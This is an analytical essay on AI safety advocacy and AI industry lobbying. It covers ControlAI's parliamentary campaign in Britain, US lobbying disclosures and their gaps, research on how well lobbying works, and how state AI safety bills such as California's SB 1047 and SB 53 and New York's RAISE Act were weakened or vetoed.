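Constituents' emails account for few of the signatures. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, and the evaluators credit these with only about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate covers only direct effects, so if an MP accepts a briefing because 30 constituents wrote in and then signs, the signature is credited to the briefing. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, used a 2019 anti-Brexit campaign with 119,362 supporters to test how well mass emails get people to write to their MP. ControlAI could run a similar experiment and also record which MPs later agreed to meet.

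The evaluators compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find that it recruited politicians unusually fast. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, recruited 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI recruited about 70 a year at Westminster, using the evaluators' dates. They also consider ControlAI's request demanding. I'm less sure, because Labour MPs could sign without contradicting their party, which had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models.

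The Labour government still hasn't introduced a bill to do this. Ministers have generally said that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it, such as in medicine or finance. More than a hundred politicians now want the government to keep its promise, but it can still choose not to.

### Who controls parliament's time

In the US, individual legislators wrote the state AI safety bills and steered them through their legislatures. British backbenchers (MPs who aren't ministers or opposition spokespeople) have a much harder time passing their own bills. The government decides what the House of Commons debates on most days, so nearly every important law starts as a government bill. A backbencher's proposal may have plenty of support and never get a vote.

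Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, tried to get around this in March 2026 by tabling an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale harm to human life. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

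Amending a government bill is a sensible tactic because the government has already set aside parliamentary time for it. But the Speaker chooses which amendments the Commons votes on, and party managers can tell government MPs to vote against them. The Commons hadn't considered Sobel's amendment by early May. By then, about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 per cent, had signed ControlAI's statement. Labour won 411 seats in 2024, so the government could still win a vote comfortably if every signatory opposed it.

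Sobel has also pursued a private member's bill, a bill that a backbencher introduces. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for these bills, and MPs who do well in a ballot get the best slots. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs turn up to force a vote. If the House hasn't debated a bill by the end of the day, a single MP can stop it from advancing by shouting "object". A bill that would cost public money also needs a resolution that only the government can propose. The private members' bills that become law are usually ones that ministers support or at least don't oppose.

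ControlAI's supporters have also secured two debates in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee has approved another in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. Ministers have to send somebody to answer and may find it embarrassing to explain the missing bill, but the debates don't require them to change the law.

Backbenchers can still sway a government that thinks its position is at risk. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on leaving the European Union. They lost, but David Cameron promised a referendum just over a year later. The People's Pledge, another of the evaluators' comparison campaigns, had helped organise that pressure. The campaign started with 61 per cent public support for a referendum and a sympathetic press, which ControlAI didn't have.

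Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law is a better model for ControlAI, because it ended with a government bill. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a Climate Change Bill about 18 months after the campaign began in 2005, and it became law in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff and a coalition of more than 100 groups, and climate change was already a familiar issue. Signing was easy for MPs, but enough of them signed to show the government that its bill would pass comfortably.

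### Who meets ministers

Ministers decide whether there will be a bill, so it matters whom they meet. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its supporters in official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one such meeting, though it also briefed the prime minister's office.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, accounted for 314 of the meetings, or about five a week. Industry participants outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants combined. The true totals are probably higher, since the disclosures leave out informal conversations and meetings with special advisers.

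The figures aren't a fair measure of ControlAI's effort, because it chose to concentrate on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. They also don't measure how much of the industry's time with ministers was spent on safety rules. The department also wants companies to build data centres and invest in Britain, so it would need to meet them often even if it were about to introduce a strict AI bill. But a minister who meets companies every week and campaigners hardly ever may, like the congressional staff, mistake the views of visitors for those of the public.

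## What the AI industry spends on lobbying, and what lobbying buys

British disclosures list the companies that ministers meet, but not what those companies spend on lobbying. American lobbying reports include spending, but they identify only the chamber or agency a company's lobbyists contacted, not the person. AI companies' spending on lobbying is growing quickly, though researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that lobbying changes much.

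### Spending in Washington

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the last quarter they earned a record $37.2 million, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. These figures cover clients in many industries and exclude company spending on in-house lobbyists. The company rows below show each company's total spending on federal lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

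| | All of 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29m | $7.1m | almost $6m | $5.9m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10m | $4.13m | $5.3m | – |
| Microsoft | $9.36m | about $2m | about $3m | – |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | – | $1.25m | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | under $3.53m | $1.56m | $1.97m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | – | $1.02m | $1.2m | $1.53m |
| Lobbyists for all six | – | 307 | 324 | – |
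| Lobbying firms' AI-related income, all clients | almost $130m | – | – | – |

Most of the 2025 company totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gives most of the first-quarter figures, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (Issue One, 2026) gives those for the second quarter. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae and, for Meta, from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure is an estimate based on the half-year total of about $5 million in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no). A dash marks a missing figure, not a quarter without lobbying. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in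 the US* (UA.News, 2026).

Lobbying spending is growing fastest among companies new to lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later, it spent about 40 times as much in a quarter. By the middle of 2026, its spending for the year had passed its 2025 total, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

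Lobbying spending by the technology industry as a whole has grown much more slowly. According to Issue One, 11 large companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, $3.7 million more than a year earlier. *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (Taffe, 2026) reports that over the same period OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Those two companies therefore account for most of the increase. Meta still spends more than both combined, but it spent about $900,000 less in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

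The number of AI lobbyists depends heavily on how they are counted. Issue One counts 324 lobbyists for six companies, roughly three for every five members of Congress, but some of them may have worked only on tax or patents. Public Citizen counts lobbyists for any client whose disclosures mention AI. On that basis, about one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI, as Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports, and the number who cite data centers rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. In Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, the US Chamber of Commerce has the most AI lobbyists, 91, ahead of Microsoft's 63. Of the 100 organisations with the most, 91 are corporations or corporate trade groups. These counts show who takes part in the debate, but they give a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a long list the same weight as one who works on nothing else.

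### What the filings leave out

A company doesn't have to break down its lobbying total by subject. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, gives the example of a lobbying firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. One entry in the firm's report lists AI alongside cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Outsiders can't tell whether most of the $60,000 went to lobbying on AI or whether AI came up in only one conversation. Searching the reports for particular words doesn't help much, because "safety" can mean protecting children online or preventing an AI system from escaping human control.

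Bloomberg Government's $130 million figure has the same weakness. The search terms behind it include self-driving cars, robotics and smart glasses, so some of the money had little to do with frontier models. Some of it also came from organisations that want AI companies restrained. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels and wants strong copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

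Even a frontier developer's lobbying spending may have little to do with safety law. Anthropic's first record quarter for lobbying spending in 2026 coincided with its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the subjects Anthropic listed included defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy".

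The reports also omit which side a company took. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) requires lobbyists to identify the specific issue, any bill number and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but not whether they wanted the bill to pass. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data center developers pay the electricity costs of their projects. The entry doesn't show whether Anthropic supported the bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point and advises readers to check companies' public positions.

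Companies can also choose how to calculate their totals. Under Method A, they use the definitions in the lobbying law, which leave out state lobbying and grassroots campaigns. Under Method C, they use the tax code's definitions, which include both but cover fewer officials in the executive branch, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010). Nvidia uses Method C, while OpenAI and Anthropic use Method A, according to Infobae. We therefore can't tell from Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic in the third quarter which of them lobbied Congress more.

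Reported totals also differ because of corporate structure. Axios gives Google's spending for the first quarter of 2026 as $2.9 million, while Munis gives Alphabet's as $4.13 million, because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. Some spending doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures at all. The defence company TurbineOne pays the firm Forbes Tate for advice on how to talk about AI in Washington, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees.

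### Why two totals for one quarter disagree

The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but the three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. That can't explain it, because a company's method affects what goes into its own total and can't make the same three totals add up to a different number.

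Double-counting is a more likely explanation. When a company with its own lobbyists also hires a lobbying firm, the firm reports the fee as income, and under House guidance the company should include it in its own reported expenses. Adding the two reports therefore counts the fee twice. Anthropic pays outside firms as well as its own staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and Nvidia is a client of at least two lobbying firms.

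The change between quarters fits this explanation. POGO's total rose 23 per cent from the second quarter to the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own filings for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The gap is therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, as we would expect if POGO's total included roughly constant fees for outside firms.

Infobae reports that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose 53.5 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Nvidia's own totals rose 72 per cent, from $1.25 million to $2.15 million. Adding $430,000 in outside fees to each quarter would make the increase 53.5 per cent. Infobae also puts Nvidia's spending for the first nine months of the year at $6.04 million. If that figure came from Nvidia's own filings, the company must have spent $2.64 million in the first quarter, but UA.News reports that the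 third quarter was its first above $2 million.

Proving this would require a list of the reports that POGO added together, but $5.79 million is the safer figure. It also implies growth of 31 per cent in one quarter, rather than the 23 per cent POGO reported.

### State capitals, Brussels and the safety groups

State spending is harder to total because each state keeps its own register, and it can be very uneven. Google reported nearly $11 million of lobbying in California for the third quarter of 2024, about twice what Alphabet spent in Washington in any quarter in the table. Most of that money went to fighting proposals to make Google pay news publishers, so the figure is not a measure of AI lobbying.

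The American Innovators Network's New York contracts totaled a little over $250,000 for 2025. That was small by Washington standards, but the network could concentrate on one legislature and a few bills, whereas Anthropic's federal total covers issues from child safety to export controls. Comparing federal totals may therefore understate how hard companies fought the state laws.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union. The estimate covers more than 700 companies and associations, so it isn't comparable with Issue One's total for 11 companies. It is more useful to compare one company's spending in both capitals. Meta declared about €10 million a year in Brussels, less than half of what it spent in Washington.

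AI safety groups spend far less on lobbying than AI companies. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that groups working on AI risk, civil rights and democratic protections typically spend in the low six figures a year. If ten such groups spent $200,000 each, they would together spend slightly less in a year than Anthropic does in one quarter. If lobbyists succeed by doing legislators' work for them, as one theory holds, these groups are at a disadvantage, because one or two lobbyists can't draft amendments in several committees at once. But Anthropic supports some of the same laws as these groups, so the gap between supporters and opponents of those laws is smaller than the gap between AI companies and safety groups.

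### What researchers find when they measure the effect

The most thorough study of which side wins lobbying fights is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They asked a random selection of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, which gave them 98 issues, and followed each one for four years. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, and policy did not change on roughly six issues in ten.

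One reason is that the two sides were often evenly matched. A large company might side with a citizens' group and a government agency against another large company. Baumgartner and colleagues also warned against concluding that money is useless. Existing policy reflects decades of influence by people with money, so a wealthy group may only need to preserve it.

The lack of a federal AI safety law helps the companies that don't want one, and it makes it hard to judge what their lobbying achieved. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies had resoundingly lost their attempt to stop state regulation, but had still had a good quarter because so little else had changed. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, which carried her remarks in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), also reports her view that lobbying explains why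 the government sends companies mild signals instead of making enforceable rules. She may be right, but most issues in Washington lead to no change in policy even when nobody spends much to prevent it.

Karam Kang (2016) tried to estimate more directly how lobbying spending affects legislation. She collected the federal energy bills of the 2007–08 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on them, and built a model in which companies choose how much to spend on changing a bill's chance of passing. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance. It was still profitable, with an estimated average return of more than 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

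Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) found that lobbying had a much larger effect on one bill. The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped America's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House in 2009 but never got a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode used share prices to infer how much each company expected to gain or lose, and compared this with its lobbying. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent. They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, while companies had spent about $700 million on lobbying.

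They also found that companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. If the same is true of AI safety laws, a dollar that Anthropic spends supporting a bill may achieve less than a dollar another company spends opposing it.

Both results depend on models of how companies decide what to spend, and we can't observe how the climate debate would have gone without lobbying. The results differ in size but don't necessarily contradict each other, because Kang averaged over many bills, most of which attracted little money, while Waxman–Markey attracted an enormous amount. A typical amendment about AI incident reports is probably closer to most of the bills Kang studied, while a federal licensing system would be closer to Waxman–Markey.

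Experiments avoid the modelling problem but can test only small parts of lobbying. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran the four experiments mentioned earlier with professional lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no effect on legislators' positions. This is evidence against the idea that lobbyists can change legislators' minds by meeting with them. It is weaker evidence against the theory that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, since that help wouldn't change the legislators' positions. Lobbyists also normally choose their targets, while an experiment has to choose them partly at random.

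Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) found that campaign donors get more access to members of Congress and their senior staff. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had given money to political campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the people were donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Members and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

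The experiment didn't track what happened after the meeting, so we don't know whether the donors got anything from it. But access could distort what legislators hear even if no donor asks for a favour. Congressional staff already misjudge what their constituents want, and staff who spend more time with donors will hear more of donors' opinions.

### Why a small effect can be worth paying for

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, examines why companies don't spend much more on politics if money buys policy cheaply. In 2000, the federal government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement, while defence companies and their employees gave roughly $10.6 million to candidates and parties. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of them, contributions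 had no significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' interests.

They concluded that most contributions are closer to participation than to investment, since most of the money comes from individuals who enjoy politics or care about the result. Their argument is mainly about contributions, on which companies spent far less than on lobbying, and it predates super PACs. It still gives us a reason to doubt claims that a small donation buys a law.

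Heavy lobbying can still make sense when it rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost the industry $2 billion. Lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point, say from 40 to 39 per cent, would then be worth $20 million to the industry:

**$2 billion × 0.01 = $20 million**

The $5.79 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a rule by 0.29 percentage points. No experiment in a state legislature could detect an effect that small. If researchers sent lobbyists to 100 legislators and left another 100 alone, they would usually miss any effect smaller than about 20 points. Lobbying could therefore be very profitable even if a study of this size found no effect.

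The $2 billion figure is invented, and the disclosure duties in the state laws now in force probably cost much less. Companies may be spending with stricter laws in mind, such as licensing or liability for disasters. They also spend much of the money seeking benefits. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Kak as saying that the lobbying aims as much to win government support for the industry as to deter regulation.

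Olson's free-rider problem also limits how much each company has reason to spend. A developer that would bear a fifth of the $2 billion gains only $4 million from each percentage point.

### Whether AI companies lobby as a bloc

Anthropic has supported AI safety laws that other companies opposed, and it outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026 for which both have reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but the filings don't support this.

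Totals for "the industry" can hide disagreement within it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in election-related donations from AI companies, executives and investors. The people it names include funders of both Leading the Future and its opponents, so the total includes money given to opposing sides.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also disagreed over whether legislation should add to developers' duties or limit their liability. Munis reports that in Illinois in early 2026, OpenAI supported a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a different bill, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents.

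OpenAI's position on regulation is the hardest of the companies' to determine. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the gift was personal. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the couple reportedly backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. A company can sincerely want one national rule and still want it to be weaker than the state laws it would replace, so we need to see the wording OpenAI asks for to judge its position.

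Meta has different priorities. In its filings for early 2026, it emphasises privacy, encryption and children's online safety as well as AI, and Issue One accuses it of trying to insert legal immunity from child safety claims into the Kids Online Safety Act. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta has released the weights of some of its models for anyone to download. A rule restricting such releases would burden Meta more than Anthropic, which keeps its weights private.

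Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to the position Steinhauser describes, though it says it wants a light national framework rather than no rules. It paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that the firm's in-house lobbyists include a former executive of Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose alumni run much of the campaign against state AI laws. The firm and its founders gave far more, $50 million, to Leading the Future, so ranking companies by lobbying spending would badly understate the firm's role.

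The companies have more in common on other subjects. They all need data centers, electricity and permits, and developers that train models on other people's work share an interest in copyright law. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. This could help them warn each other about dangerous models, but it would also make it easier for them to coordinate. Thirty-one lobbyists from outside firms worked for two or more of Issue One's six companies in the second quarter of 2026. A firm can't easily lobby for one client against another, so these shared lobbyists are probably most useful where their clients agree.

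## State AI safety bills: what passed, what was weakened and when

Successive versions of a bill often show which clauses a company managed to change, information that lobbying reports don't include. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in six states worked on AI bills that went through enough versions to compare. Several of these bills lost their strongest duties, often after legislators had voted for them.

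### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down and submit to outside audits, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

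Wiener softened the bill on 15 August, before the Assembly's final vote. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only if a violation, such as skipping required tests, caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The amendments also dropped a planned new agency. Other amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, instead of only sending them to the new agency.

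Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was likely to be "a feasible compliance burden", as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports. Elon Musk also supported the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Other companies still opposed the amended bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*.

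Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, they argued that methods for testing AI models were still in their infancy, and that the bill focused on hypothetical extreme risks while largely ignoring harms such as deepfakes. Their letter is dated 15 August, the day Wiener announced his amendments, so they probably did not assess the new text before sending it. Wiener told The New Republic that members of Congress had never lobbied against one of his state bills before.

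This letter gave Newsom political cover to veto the bill, because he could point to opposition from members of his own party instead of from companies. Some other opponents also had no frontier model to protect. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, feared that the bill would make developers of open models liable for what other people did with them.

### What the polls on SB 1047 found

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could each cite a poll. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that voters supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25. A month earlier, voters had opposed it by 46 per cent to 28 in a survey by the firm Bold Decision, summarised in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

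The wording explains much of the difference. Bold Decision told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might take jobs out of California. It gave no arguments for the bill and didn't mention that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) favours regulation, but its result is more believable because it wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who is sceptical of regulating AI, and included arguments from both sides.

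Even in AIPI's poll, the bill's lead fell from 37 points to 26 when people compared the two sides' arguments, and to 15 when they heard who was on each side. An expensive industry campaign could presumably have reduced it further. AIPI acknowledges that AI was less salient than other political issues at the time, so Newsom had little reason to think that many voters would hold a veto against him.

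AIPI also asked about the changes Anthropic wanted. In its *Poll*, 65 per cent of Californians supported the bill as it then stood, and a strong majority didn't want it made less aggressive. Wiener still adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. He may well have been right, because few respondents can have known how "reasonable care" differs from "reasonable assurance", and he needed at least one large developer to say it could accept the bill.

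### The reasons Newsom gave for his veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether companies were using a model in high-risk settings.

These objections apply almost equally well to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because it also covers only the largest models and applies regardless of where companies use them. The main difference is that SB 53 demands much less of developers. It is therefore hard to believe that the reasons in the veto message were decisive, though this doesn't prove that lobbying was. Newsom had also asked for a law based on evidence, and the working group he appointed after the veto published its recommendations before SB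 53 reached him.

Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and labelling, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call. A governor can therefore veto the strictest AI bill and still tell voters he has regulated AI.

### The duties that SB 53 lost

SB 53 originally included audits but not SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing dangerous models. The Assembly's privacy committee approved that version 10–0. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) records that Wiener then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

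| Provision | When the committee first approved it | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the heaviest duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Risk assessments of models for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for a state agency |
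| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department |

Six days after the last amendments came out, the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. These are good conditions for what Culpepper calls quiet politics. A voter who checked the record would see that committee members voted for a bill with audits and senators later voted for one without them, but not who wanted the audits removed.

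According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it did so after weeks of negotiating over the wording. Anthropic said it already followed the standards the law would require, so it probably gave up little by supporting the final version.

Accounts of the other companies' positions differ. GovTech describes Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's most vocal opponents, while IAPP says that neither opposed it in public. The committee's summary of opponents may explain this, because it lists trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet but neither company. OpenAI did lobby. *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California* quotes an August letter in which OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Newsom that state rules work best when they complement federal and global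 ones.

### What Hochul changed in New York

New York's RAISE Act changed after both houses had passed it. NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, and the American Innovators Network had failed to stop the bill in the legislature. In November 2025 they were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

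Hochul signed the bill the next month, but only after its sponsors had agreed to large changes. Her version dropped the legislature's ban on releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul also replaced the legislature's definition of large developers, which covered those that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

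Hochul didn't give the industry everything it wanted. She refused to veto the bill, kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee developers. But she removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the only part of the bill that could have stopped a company from selling a product.

Governors are an obvious target for companies that have lost in the legislature. To remove a clause on the floor, a lobbyist must persuade dozens of legislators, some of whom sponsored the bill, whereas a governor is one person who worries about the whole state's economy and can demand changes in return for a signature. In New York, lobbyists also had six months between the final vote and the signature to make their case.

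The governors who vetoed or weakened these bills in California, New York and Colorado were all Democrats. Democrats gained six governorships in the November 2026 elections, for a total of 30, according to Lau and colleagues. Judging by these cases, having more Democratic governors may not be enough to produce stronger AI laws.

### Colorado's law after it passed

When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, he told legislators he had "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A year later he signalled support for a federal moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws, Pluribus News reported.

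Legislators had expected to revise the law in their regular 2025 session, but couldn't agree on how. Polis then put it on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to deal with the state budget. Jesse Paul, a Colorado reporter, told Tech Policy Press that special sessions there normally last three days, and that this one took six largely because of the AI law. The session ended with the delay described earlier. Axios (2025) called the episode "a clear example of tech lobbying power hobbling state policy plans".

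Opponents then turned to the courts. The US Justice Department intervened against the law in 2026, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). A court blocked enforcement three days later. When legislators replaced the law in May, the state was already unable to enforce it.

The replacement focuses on automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as decisions about jobs or loans. The delay, the lawsuit and the replacement each raised a different technical question, so anyone who wanted to defend the law would have had to follow it for two years.

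### Utah and Connecticut

Utah's HB 286 was a Republican version of SB 53 with extra protection for children. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds, and would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Companies with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

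A state House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. But on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that the administration had said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children, but HB 286 failed despite its child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the state senate, while Keith says its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it.

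Utah's Republican legislators were choosing between a Republican president and their voters' opinions on an issue that few people base their vote on. AP reports that about six in ten Republicans in a national Quinnipiac poll the following month wanted government to do more about AI, and that AI bills stalled in Louisiana and Missouri because of the administration's resistance. The industry also opposed HB 286, so we can't tell how much its lobbying mattered once the White House had intervened.

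In Connecticut, state senator James Maroney's third attempt at an AI bill, SB 5, passed with votes from both parties on 1 May 2026. Opposition from Governor Ned Lamont had helped defeat the first. SB 5 covers AI in employment, consumer services and platforms that young people use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A technology trade association asked Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it.

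Few of SB 5's duties concern catastrophic risk, so it is mostly not an AI safety law in the sense used here. But it is a useful comparison because Maroney had narrowed his proposal before the lobbyists saw it. The Los Angeles Times found the same pattern in other states, where legislators whose broad bills had failed returned with narrower ones. A bill can therefore appear to pass unchanged when its sponsor had already dropped the parts that industry would have fought hardest.

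### Audits return in Illinois and California

Illinois went in the opposite direction. Its SB 315 added the annual independent audits that California had dropped less than a year earlier.

OpenAI had wanted a law in Illinois. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane said the company was trying to get large states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. He counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target. Yet in August 2025 he had lobbied Newsom against rules like those in California's SB 53. Perhaps OpenAI decided the law was harmless after seeing the final wording. It may also have preferred to spread a mild law across the country before some state passed a harsher one.

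Illinois's version isn't an exact copy, though, because it requires audits. The audits don't test whether a model is safe, but even a developer that has promised little in its framework now has to pay an outsider to check that it is keeping those promises.

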